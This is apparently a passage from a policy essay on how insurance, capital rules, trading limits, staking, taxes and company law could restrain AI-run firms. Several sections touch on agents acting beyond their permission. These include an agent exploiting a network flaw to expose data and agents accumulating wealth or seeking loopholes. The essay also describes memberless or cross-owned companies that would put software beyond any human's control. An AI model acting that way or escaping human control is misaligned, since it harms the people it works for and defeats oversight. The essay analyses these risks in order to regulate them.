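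Compulsory insurance limits risk through the premium. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it, so the firm would spend $2 million on the precaution to save $5 million on the premium. Together they would cost $7 million, and a firm that expected to earn less than that from the work would do better to give it up. Hardly any firm in this position would buy the cover voluntarily, because its expected loss without insurance is only $100,000. Shavell shows that a judgment-proof firm that cares only about its average result never buys cover, and an agent told to maximise expected profit fits that description.

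The insurer must be able to tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured firm has no reason to spend the $2 million. Compulsory cover could then make accidents more likely. Even partial cover can have this effect, because paying the premium leaves the firm with less to lose. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left at risk if the harm exceeds the cover. Where insurers can't tell how careful a firm is, a minimum capital rule may work better.

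An insurer can easily check that a factory has sprinklers, but not how well its staff behave at night. AI agents fall between these two cases. An insurer could inspect an agent's permissions and read complete logs of what it did, which no employer has for human staff. But predicting what the agent will do in a new situation would be much harder, and the firm could replace the underlying model the day after the inspection.

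### What bank capital rules do to growth

Bank regulators, who in most countries follow shared international standards, require a bank to fund a minimum share of its assets with its owners' money, called equity. If the minimum is 10%, a bank with $100 million of equity can hold up to $1 billion of assets by borrowing the other $900 million. If it then loses $50 million, half its equity is gone, and it must raise new equity or shrink to $500 million of assets.

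Profit, by contrast, raises the bank's asset limit. If the bank earns $10 million and keeps it, its equity rises to $110 million and it may hold $1.1 billion of assets. The rule therefore limits growth through borrowing but not growth from retained profit.

The difference matters for an AI-run firm that reinvests everything. Let *a* be what the firm earns on its assets, *i* the interest rate on its debt and *k* the minimum share of equity. If the firm borrows as much as the rule allows, it grows at a yearly rate of

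(*a* − (1 − *k*) × *i*) / *k*.

If the firm earns 8% on its assets and borrows at 5%, the results are:

| Minimum share of equity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 100% (no borrowing) | 8% |

Raising the requirement from 10% to 20% slows the firm a great deal. But even under a complete ban on borrowing, it could still grow 8% a year, doubling every nine years. Regulators could raise the requirement as a firm grew, as they already do for the largest banks, but they could not push its growth below that rate this way. Most companies outside finance borrow far less than banks, so the same rule would slow them less. A firm that rents its computers and buildings would need little equity under a rule based on assets.

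Some of the reasons governments regulate bank capital may not apply to AI-run firms. Shavell mentions that depositors usually don't know how risky their bank is, that public deposit insurance often charges risky and safe banks the same, and that one bank's failure can cause others to fail. The last concern would apply to AI-run firms if they lent heavily to one another.

Equity also gives accident victims less protection than it seems to. In a US bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on specific property collect from that property before victims do, so a firm could meet a capital requirement and still leave little for the people it harmed.

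### Limits checked before each trade

Capital and insurance help pay for losses. Securities regulators also use a rule that prevents some losses, and it is the closest precedent for controlling what an agent may risk.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in 2010 for brokers with direct access to stock exchanges. A broker must set limits in advance on the credit each customer may use and on the capital the broker itself may commit. According to SEC staff, the broker's systems must check every order and block those that exceed the limits. The systems must also catch obvious errors. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

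Knight Capital, which handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, had no such block on its most important limit. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers in July 2012. On 1 August, orders meant for the new software instead triggered an old program on that server, which Knight had not used since 2003. The program no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost over $460 million.

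Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Staff had to notice the breach on a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. If the limit had stopped trading at $2 million and the shares had lost the same percentage of their value, the loss would have been about $140,000.

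In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule. The fine was small compared with the loss, which Knight itself bore. Knight was not judgment-proof and already had a strong reason to avoid the accident, so putting more money at stake would probably not have helped, but an automatic limit would have.

A similar rule for AI agents could require banks and cloud companies to refuse any payment or contract that took a firm over a preset limit. The limit would have to cover all of a firm's agents together, because ten thousand agents that each stay within $1 million can still commit $10 billion.

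The SEC lets each broker choose its own limits, using "reasonable business judgment", according to a legal summary on Mondaq. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, changed them during the day without proper approval, or relied on several separate controls without checking the total. An AI-run firm that set its own limits would also be tempted to make them too loose, and it could also fail to check its total risk.

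Market access rules also depend on every order passing through a broker and having a known price. A bank could apply a similar check to a payment, but it would be hard to apply one to an agent that gives dangerous medical advice or deletes a customer's records, because the possible harm has no known monetary value when the agent acts. Because the rules limit exposure relative to a firm's capital, a firm with more capital can set a higher limit.

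### Deposits that software can confiscate

Blockchains, shared digital ledgers that no single party controls, can enforce bonds automatically. On Ethereum, one of the largest, anyone who wants to help confirm transactions must deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency. If a participant signs two conflicting versions of the ledger, the network's software destroys part of the deposit. No court has to find or identify the participant, so the method suits agents that have no legal identity.

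Developers are extending this idea, called staking, to the work agents do. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard published in 2025, provides a register where an agent can ask others to check its work. The checkers might repeat the task and stake money on their answer, though the standard leaves the penalties to whoever runs the checking service.

Staking works well on Ethereum because software can prove that someone signed two conflicting records. Software cannot prove that an agent misled a customer or defrauded a supplier, so a human or another AI has to judge, and the firm might bribe or deceive the judge. The deposit also does little to deter cheating if it is small compared with what the firm could gain. A firm that staked $10,000 and saw a chance to steal $1 million would accept losing the deposit.

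Staking slows growth only slightly. If a firm that earns 10% a year had to lock up a tenth of its capital in deposits that earned 3%, it would still grow by 9.3% a year. Splitting into many identities would not help the firm, since each would need its own deposit.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurers have been adding cover for AI risks to some policies and removing it from others. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than promised. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) lists Munich Re and AXA XL among other sellers of specialised cover, which can insure against false outputs and breaches of intellectual property.

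Ordinary cyber insurance, a market worth nearly $15 billion in 2025, is poorly suited to AI agents because policies usually require a security event such as a break-in. An agent given access to a company's network to repair weaknesses might instead exploit one and expose private data. The company would suffer a loss without a conventional hacker, and perhaps without any unauthorised access. Most cyber insurers told Reuters that they were clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI. Some were discussing exclusions for cases in which one model causes losses at many companies, or in which an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

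General business liability cover is shrinking faster. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. More US insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, and that most policyholders had not checked their policies.

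By contrast, some British insurers now state expressly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Elsewhere, many policies do not mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, relays a warning that this omission could lead to disputes over claims.

Certification could give insurers some of the information they lack. In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the United States, published AIUC-1, a standard for agents. Auditors test an agent against the standard, and the company offers insurance alongside the certificate. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to combine insurance with controls like those in the market access rule. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company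 runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

These firms stand to gain if the problem looks serious. Erin Kenneally said on a podcast that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, notes that Kenneally's new company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk.

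### Compulsory cover and state backstops

Liability is becoming a bigger part of US policy on AI just as insurers withdraw. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the Trump administration's support for using lawsuits to enforce AI safety. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither change would do much to deter a judgment-proof firm.

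The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 to require insurance for dangerous AI systems and to let courts award extra damages for near misses. The flaw that gives the firm in the example a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster might also give it a 10% chance of a minor accident. If courts added $100 million to the damages for the minor accident, the expected penalty would be $10 million, equal to the expected harm of the disaster. The firm could not pay $100 million either, so the proposal also needs insurance.

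In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) suggests that the leading AI developers form a mutual insurer, owned by its members. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to insist that the others be careful. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and fund shared safety research. Dattani, who co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a stake in such ideas. Existing members might set standards that newcomers could not afford to meet.

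US nuclear power already combines compulsory insurance with a shared pool. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires plants to carry private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, which would raise about $16 billion in total. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide what to do. The pool has never paid out, so nobody knows how well it would work.

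A state backstop of this kind lets firms insure risks that private companies refuse to cover, but the public then bears part of the loss. Unless the government charges riskier firms more, it recreates the judgment-proof problem, with taxpayers covering losses that the firms cause. Supporters may not intend the backstop to limit AI. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants government action to build an insurance market that speeds up the use of AI. Insurance can help an AI-run firm grow because customers and lenders are more willing to deal with an insured firm.

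### Accidents that insurers cannot price or pool

Insurers set premiums from past claims, and agents have produced few. Insurers could learn little about rare disasters even from a perfect record. If they watched 100 firms like the one in the example for a year, they would have a 37% chance of seeing no disaster if the firms skipped the precaution and a 61% chance if the firms took it. A year without a disaster would therefore not tell them whether the right premium was $10 million or $5 million. By the time they had enough data, the firms would probably be using different models.

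A more serious problem is that firms running copies of the same agent may all fail at once. Suppose the 100 firms each pay a $10 million premium, which gives the insurer $1 billion a year. If their accidents are independent, the insurer will face one disaster a year on average, and in more than 99 years out of 100 it will face no more than four, costing $4 billion in total. If all the firms run the same model and fail together, the average yearly loss is still $1 billion, but each year there is a 1% chance of losing $100 billion at once, several times what the world spends on cyber insurance in a year.

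Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same point to the Financial Times in 2025. He said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses. Hadfield and Koh cite an earlier example from finance, the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse.

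Insurers could charge higher premiums for agents that many other firms also use. Ethereum does something similar with deposits. A participant who breaks the rules alone loses a small part of their deposit, but the penalty rises if many others break them in the same few weeks, up to the whole deposit. This gives participants a reason to run different software from one another.

Some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, are too large for capital, bonds or insurance to cover. For such risks, lawmakers have to rely mainly on Shavell's other remedies (direct safety rules and criminal penalties for the people in charge), because these do not depend on what the firm can pay.

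### An advantage for firms that are already rich

If a rule required $400 million in capital, a firm with $10 billion could meet it and still have 96% of its money to invest elsewhere, while a newcomer with $10 million could not enter the market. Treating them differently is reasonable because the rich firm has more to lose and will take more care. But the rule also protects the rich firm from competition and gives an agent with an open-ended goal one more reason to accumulate money.

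Compulsory insurance is fairer to newcomers if the premium depends on risk instead of size. Shavell adds that a firm can often borrow against its expected profits to pay a premium, which individuals usually can't do. Small firms would still be at a disadvantage if insurers refused to cover AI at any price, because a large firm could meet the requirement from its own assets.

If a firm can get insurance, the more dangerous it is, the more the premiums slow its growth. If a firm with $1 billion in assets earned 10% a year and caused $20 million of expected harm a year, a fair premium would reduce its growth from 10% to 8%. If it caused $1 million of expected harm a year, it would grow by 9.9%.

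## Could progressive taxes slow the growth of AI-held wealth?

Unlike an insurance premium, which slows only dangerous firms, a tax can also slow safe ones. A progressive tax, whose rate rises with the amount taxed, could even stop AI-held wealth from growing. But this would take rates many times higher than those governments have recently debated, and firms pay less ordinary company tax on profits they reinvest.

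### What a tax does to compounding

An AI-run firm that earned 30% a year on its wealth and reinvested all of it would double its wealth about every 2.6 years. If the government took 2% of that wealth at the end of each year, $100 million would grow to $130 million in the first year and then drop to $127.4 million after the tax. The doubling time would rise only to about 2.9 years.

With a return of *r* and a tax rate of *t*, the firm's wealth is multiplied by (1 + *r*) × (1 − *t*) each year. It stops growing when this factor equals 1, which requires a tax rate of *r*/(1 + *r*), or about 23% here.

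The same 2% wealth tax takes 42% of the year's profit from a firm that earns 5% on its wealth, but less than 9% from one that earns 30%. With the tax, the slower-growing firm takes 24 years to double its wealth instead of 14.

### How a rising rate sets a ceiling

Suppose a government taxed a firm's wealth above $10 billion at 40% a year. A firm that began the year with $18.2 billion and earned 30% would have $23.6 billion. It would owe 40% of the $13.6 billion above the threshold and end the year with $18.2 billion again. A smaller firm with the same return would grow towards that size, and a larger one would shrink towards it.

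The ceiling on a firm's wealth depends on its return. A firm that earned 10% would level off at $11.8 billion. A firm that earned more than 67% would have no ceiling, because a 40% tax on nearly all its wealth would still take less than it had earned that year. To cap every firm's wealth, the top rate therefore has to exceed *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the fastest-growing firm's return, which nobody knows in advance.

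An owner could avoid a cap on firm size by moving profits into another firm, but a tax on the owner's total wealth would still apply to those profits if the law counted all of the owner's holdings together.

### Which taxes reach reinvested profits

A tax on profit leaves a firm with less to reinvest. A tax on retained profit falls directly on reinvestment, since a firm that pays out all its profit owes nothing. The table shows how fast two firms would grow under various taxes if they reinvested all their after-tax profit.

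| Tax | Firm earning 30% | Firm earning 8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 8% |
| 21% of profit | 23.7% | 6.3% |
| 21% of profit, with reinvested profit deductible | 30% | 8% |
| Retained profit, at the US rates of 1936 | 23.9% | 6.4% |
| 2% of wealth | 27.4% | 5.8% |
| 90% of any profit above 8% of capital | 10.2% | 8% |

The third row is closer to current US law than the second. The federal tax on company profits is 21%, but since 2025 companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. A firm that spent its whole profit on servers and robots might report no taxable profit until it slowed that spending. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) similarly note in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that when companies borrow, deductions for depreciation and interest together come close to exempting an ordinary return on capital from tax.

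The effect of taxes on computing power and tokens depends on who pays them. Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on owning computers as a tax on productive capital, which would discourage firms from building more computing capacity. They treat a tax on tokens as a sales tax on AI services, and would charge it only to final customers for as long as people remain the economy's main consumers. A firm whose agents worked on its own business would then pay no token tax. Even without that exemption, a firm that turned $1 million of tokens into $10 million of profit would lose only 1% of its profit to a 10% token tax.

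### Roosevelt's tax on large companies

The fear that firms could gain control of the economy by reinvesting their profits is almost a century old. Bank's *Taxing Bigness* quotes a memorandum that Adolf Berle, an adviser to Franklin Roosevelt, wrote for the 1932 presidential campaign. Berle complained that the managers of large corporations kept back profits "to satisfy unrestrained ambitions for expansion". He and Gardiner Means had calculated that at the growth rates of the late 1920s, 200 companies would absorb practically all American industry within 30 years. That did not happen, which is a reason to be wary of projecting any growth rate far ahead.

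In his *Message to Congress on Tax Revision*, President Roosevelt (1935) complained that the smallest corporation paid the same rate as one a thousand times its size. He asked Congress to replace the flat 13.75% tax on company profits with rates from 10.75% for small companies to 16.75% for the largest. Congress narrowed the range to 12.5–15%. If two firms of equal size each earned 10% a year before tax and reinvested what was left after tax, the one taxed at 12.5% would be only about 7% larger after 30 years than the one taxed at 15%.

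Bank thinks Roosevelt mainly wanted the tax to establish that the government could tax large companies differently, though historians have often dismissed it as a gesture to voters. Bank also thinks business lobbyists fought even these small differences in rates because later governments could widen them. A Senate bill from the same year shows how wide the differences might have become, with rates rising from 2% to 25% on the largest returns to capital.

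Graduated U.S. corporate tax rates lasted more than 80 years, according to Tax Notes, but by the end the top two rates were 34% and 35%. Because of a surcharge meant to cancel the benefit of the lower brackets, a company with $200,000 of profit paid 39% on its last dollar, a higher rate than a company with $1 billion of profit paid. Congress returned to a flat rate in 2017, and House Democrats later tried and failed to bring back graduated rates.

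Roosevelt expected large companies to split into subsidiaries that each qualified for a low rate. To discourage this, he proposed taxing dividends that one company paid to another. Congress made 10% of such dividends taxable in 1935 and 15% in 1936. At a 15% tax rate, the tax took about 2% of a dividend each time a company passed it up to its parent, so it mattered most to groups with many layers of subsidiaries.

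Economists disagree about whether the tax worked. Morck describes it as part of a highly successful plan to make layered business groups unprofitable. Bank and Cheffins (2010), in *The Corporate Pyramid Fable*, reply that such groups were already rare outside the utility industry, where the 1935 law on holding companies broke them up. But Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2013), in *The Great Pyramids of America*, collected historical ownership data and found that large groups dominated many industries until the middle of the century. If they are right, the groups were common enough for the tax to matter, but any effect it had took many years.

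### The 1936 tax on undistributed profits

The closest precedent for a tax on reinvestment came in 1936. Rich shareholders faced personal tax rates of up to 79%, so they saved a great deal of tax if their companies kept the profits. The Senate Finance Committee's *Revenue Bill of 1936* (1936) reproduces a Treasury estimate that companies would withhold more than $4.5 billion from shareholders that year, which would cost the government over $1.3 billion in revenue.

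Roosevelt wanted a tax on retained profits to replace the existing corporate income tax. Congress kept the income tax and added a weaker version of his proposal. The new tax rate was 7% on retained profit up to a tenth of a company's total profit, and it rose in steps to 27% on anything retained beyond 60%. Under the new tax, a company that retained all its profit owed 20.5% of it, while one that paid everything out owed nothing.

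Many companies responded by paying larger dividends. William Christie and Vikram Nanda found in 1994 that the plan had raised share prices on average, even though it increased companies' tax bills. Investors apparently doubted that managers would spend the retained money well. Owners who are unsure what their AI agents are trying to achieve might have the same doubt about money the agents retain.

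The tax on retained profit was less successful at restraining large companies. Charles Calomiris and Glenn Hubbard found in 1995 that most companies avoided the highest rates, and that those that paid them tended to be smaller, growing firms that could not easily raise outside money. A large company could pay a dividend and then sell new shares, and an AI-run firm could do the same. Such a tax works best when a firm's owners would rather spend their dividends than reinvest them. Owners who wanted an AI-run firm to expand could put the dividends straight back into it after paying personal tax on them.

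Business groups blamed the tax for the recession that began in 1937. Congress reduced it to a token amount in 1938 and let it end after 1939, so it applied at full strength for only two years.

### Taxing exceptional profits

In July 1940, as the United States rearmed, Roosevelt asked for a "steeply graduated" excess profits tax (Tax Foundation, 1940). Companies could calculate their normal profit as either their average earnings from 1936 to 1939 or a fixed return on their capital. Congress later set that return at 8% on the first $5 million of capital and less above that. By 1942 the tax rate on profit above the normal level was 90%.

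The tax in the last row of the table suits a runaway firm because it acts on how fast a firm grows, whatever its size. It cuts growth from 30% to about 10% but doesn't affect a firm that earns 8%. The drawback is that it discourages risky investments, because it taxes the high returns of those that succeed without sharing the losses of those that fail. The United States accepted the tax in wartime and repealed it in 1945.

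In 2020 Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, proposed a permanent version, also to limit the power of the largest companies. He would charge steeply rising rates on profits above an ordinary return, and exempt the ordinary return by letting firms deduct all their investment immediately. That deduction protects useful investment, but it would also let an AI-run firm owe little or nothing for as long as it reinvested everything.

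Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the same year, AI companies would voluntarily commit to giving away part of any enormous future profits. The share would rise as profits grew relative to the world economy. In one illustration, a company would give nothing until its profit passed 0.1% of world output, now more than $100 billion, and would give half of any profit above 10% of world output. No leading company is known to have signed such a clause. OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

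In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic supported progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies. In April, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in the growth of AI. Such a fund would spread the gains without slowing the firms that produce them, and a government that depended on the fund's dividends would have a reason to let those firms grow.

### Harvesting an AI's capital

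Korinek and Lockwood also ask how to tax AI systems that own all the capital and use much of what it produces for their own purposes. Taxes on wages and people's spending would then raise very little, so the government would have to tax the capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because whatever people take now can no longer grow. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council, and Anthropic had no input into the paper.)

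In the model, an AI turns each unit of capital into *A* units by the end of the year, including the original capital. It reinvests a share γ and spends the rest on its own goals. With a tax rate of τ, its capital changes each year by a factor of

(1 − τ) × γ*A*.

In the simplest version, the tax rate that is best for people equals the rate at which they discount the future, often estimated at about 4% a year. If people are less willing to accept low consumption now for more later, and the AI's capital would grow by 20% a year without a tax, the best rate is about 11%.

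The AI's capital would still grow by about 15% a year under the 4% tax and by 7% under the 11% tax. Stopping the growth would take a tax of about 17%. The lower rates are best only because the model measures what people consume and leaves out the power that comes with owning everything. A government that feared that power would choose a higher rate and accept less tax revenue later.

Arbel and colleagues suggest that high taxes may discourage effort less among AIs than among people, because AIs may have no clear sense of leisure. Korinek and Lockwood's AI divides its resources between spending and investment in the same proportions at any tax rate, though this follows from the goal they assume. Neither argument addresses tax avoidance, and an AI that doesn't tire of work might also keep looking for loopholes.

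### The case for a global tax on capital

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel, argues that a highly progressive global tax on capital will be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. In the past, they say, machines needed workers, so each extra machine earned less than the last and wages rose. They argue that this check on inequality will disappear once machines can do all the work, and that nearly everything will then end up with those who start out richest, save the most and invest for the highest long-run growth.

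When growth comes from accumulating capital, a progressive tax that discourages saving slows the whole economy for as long as it lasts. People who want to restrain AI-held wealth would want that slower accumulation, but the public would also lose some of the growth.

One proposed alternative is a higher tax on large inheritances. People tend to care less about their heirs' money than their own, so this tax should do less to discourage saving. But an AI-run firm never dies, so the tax would reach it only when a human owner died. Another alternative is a minimum rate of spending, like the 5% of assets that US foundations must generally spend each year. If a firm that earned a 30% annual return had to pay out four-fifths of its profit, and its owners had to spend the money, the firm would grow by 6% a year.

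In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes Trammell and Patel's claims that the share of income going to workers will fall to zero and that the tax is then the only remedy. Zvi, replying to them in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated and sometimes absurd assumptions. The assumption that matters most for growth is that returns stay high as capital accumulates. If some valuable work still needs people, the firm's 30% return will fall as it expands, and its growth will slow even without a tax. Trammell and Patel agree that this has been true until now, but expect advanced robotics to change it.

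### California's vote on a billionaire tax

In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of the state's billionaires, by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). The health care union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion. Opponents spent $378 million to defeat it, or about 38 cents for each $100 of expected tax. A fortune growing by 30% a year would have made up the 5% in about ten weeks.

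Money was only one reason for the defeat. Governor Gavin Newsom and some of his usual Democratic allies opposed the measure, and critics warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax payments with them. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. Only another popular vote can undo that ban. The union plans to try again in 2028.

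Taxes on high incomes did much better that year. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback despite big wins* (2026) reports that Washington's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million and that Colorado's voters adopted higher rates for higher incomes. But these taxes would have little effect on an AI-run firm that reinvested all its profits, because its owners would receive little income until they took a dividend or sold their shares.

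In 2025, France's National Assembly voted down a yearly minimum tax of 2% on fortunes of at least €100 million. According to Prospect's article *Gabriel Zucman*, Bernard Arnault, the country's richest man, accused the economist who designed the tax of wanting to destroy the French economy. For a fortune growing by 30% a year, the tax would have added about three months to the doubling time.

### Valuation, flight and nominal owners

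Officials must value every asset to levy a wealth tax, but a private firm whose main assets are trained agents and data has no market price. The government could accept payment in shares, taking 2% of them each year without valuing them, but this works only for a flat tax. Under a progressive tax, officials would still have to value the firm to know which rate applied. The number of rich countries with a general wealth tax fell from 12 in 1990 to four in 2017, partly because of such difficulties, according to the OECD.

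Taxes appear to drive away fewer wealthy people than the California campaign suggested. Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues estimated in 2024 that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point in Scandinavia reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by roughly 2%. Capital moves more easily than people. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax, so that all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after nearly a decade with a 5% return, but after about a year and a half with a 30% return. The 15% global minimum tax on company profits reduces the gain from moving but does not cover wealth. Land can't be moved abroad, but Trammell and Patel estimate that all natural resources together generate only about 5% of world income.

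Lawmakers also have to decide whether to tax the firm or its owners. If 100 million people each held $100,000 of shares in an AI-run firm worth $10 trillion, no tax on billionaires would reach that wealth. A tax on the firm would reach it, but part of the cost would fall on people of modest means. Bank raises the same objection to graduated corporate rates, since many lower-income families own shares in the largest companies and many rich people own small ones.

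A firm that belonged to a charitable foundation would have no human owner to tax. Even if the foundation had to give away 5% of its assets every year, a firm that earned a 30% return could still grow by 23.5%.

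## Can the law reach agents that run on crypto networks?

Officials usually enforce a tax, a licence or a capital requirement through a bank account or other property in somebody's name. An AI agent that keeps its money on a blockchain could operate without a bank account, and perhaps without an owner. The law could still reach most such agents through the businesses and people they depend on, which would be harder to avoid as an agent grew.

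### Wallets, smart contracts and DAOs

Many computers jointly keep a blockchain's ledger, so no bank decides who may use it. Willett (2024) explains the basic parts in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a US appeals court opinion. A wallet has a public address, to which others send money, and a secret key, which works like a password. Any person or program that has the key can spend the money. The ledger is a permanent public record of every payment, but it lists addresses instead of names.

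A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs when somebody sends it money or an instruction. It might hand over a digital ticket once a buyer has paid. Some smart contracts have an operator who can change them. Others are immutable, which means nobody can change or remove them, including the people who wrote them.

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) uses smart contracts to apply its rules and manage its funds. Its members usually vote with tokens that anyone can buy. Despite the name, people normally make the decisions, so a DAO is not an AI agent.

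In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2014) imagines a program that stores backup files for customers. They pay it in bitcoin, which it spends on storage and processing. Trading software already moved large sums in 2014, but through accounts in the name of a person or company. The backup program would not need such an account. It could even run vending machines by paying people to restock them.

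A business without owners would have nobody to pay dividends to, so it could reinvest all its profit. Bayern mentions the more benign possibility that it could charge less because it would not need to make a profit. Which it did would depend on the goal its designer had given it.

### A company without members

An agent's earnings legally belong to its principal. If the agent has no principal, it is unclear who could own land or sign a lease on its behalf. Bayern's solution is to put the software in charge of a limited liability company (LLC), a common type of American business whose owners are called members.

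A founder sets up the company and adopts internal rules under which it does whatever the software decides. The founder then transfers the software and its equipment to the company and resigns as its only member. The company, unlike the software, is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and hire a lawyer.

The obvious obstacle is a model law, adopted by several states, that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that founders can opt out, because the law does not list the rule among those a company must accept. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2021) accepts that the method works but warns that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. Matthew Scherer, another critic, thinks courts would refuse to let a company continue after its last member had left.

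Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replies that the founder could set up two companies, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would still have a member, but neither would have a human one. Or human members could stay under voting rules so strict that they could never agree to overrule the software.

No court is known to have ruled on these methods. Even if they work, a memberless company is easier to reach than software with no legal form. The state can dissolve it, a bank would ask who runs it, and it must keep an address where plaintiffs can deliver court papers. The founder remains liable for their own negligence, so Bayern thinks a selfish developer has little reason to form a company.

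### What Wyoming and Tennessee allow

The Wyoming Legislature's *Senate File No. SF0038* (2021) let DAOs register as LLCs and describe themselves as "algorithmically managed", but required each to have at least one member.

A year later, the Wyoming Legislature's *Senate File No. SF0068* (2022) tightened the law. Members must either manage the DAO themselves or share its management with smart contracts that can be updated. A DAO must also dissolve if all its members have withdrawn or if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyo. Stat. § 17-31-114* (2021) lets any interested party ask a court to enforce this. The section does not define how much control is enough, so a person who could intervene but never did might satisfy it.

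Tennessee's law is looser. *Tenn. Code Ann. § 48-250-108* (2022) lets a smart contract manage the organisation without sharing that role with members. *Tenn. Code § 48-250-113* (2022) lists a year of inactivity and the lack of a lawful purpose among the grounds for dissolution, but not the lack of a human in control.

This does not permit an ownerless firm. The Tennessee Legislature's *Tenn. Code § 48-250-104* requires at least one member to sign the founding document and the organisation to keep a registered agent (a contact for legal papers) in the state. K&L Gates' *Beyond a Reasonable DAOubt* (2022) adds that the smart contract must be amendable. The state's general company law might also require a member. Still, an AI agent choosing where to register would probably prefer Tennessee to Wyoming, and states have competed for incorporations before.

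### Ooki DAO

Most DAOs never register anywhere. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, a US court had to decide whether a regulator could sue one anyway.

From 2019 a company called bZeroX ran software that let anyone with an Ethereum wallet bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company held keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and redirect funds. In August 2021 it handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to run the software. According to the CFTC, the US commodities regulator, the founders believed this would put the business beyond regulators' reach.

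The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022 for running an unregistered exchange and failing to check its customers' identities. It delivered the court papers through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this method of delivery and agreed that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people joined for a common purpose. The CFTC had argued that token holders joined the group by voting, as Ifrah Law explains.

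Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023. The Northern District of California's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, the maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations. The court also banned further violations and ordered the website shut down, which Orrick wrote might be the only way to give the ban any effect. The order therefore also addressed American web hosts and domain name companies, according to The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case*.

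Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* points out that a default judgment is a weak precedent. The court's reasoning also depends on people at almost every step. Token holders made the DAO an association, and the court had jurisdiction over it partly because some of them voted and its founders promoted it while in the United States.

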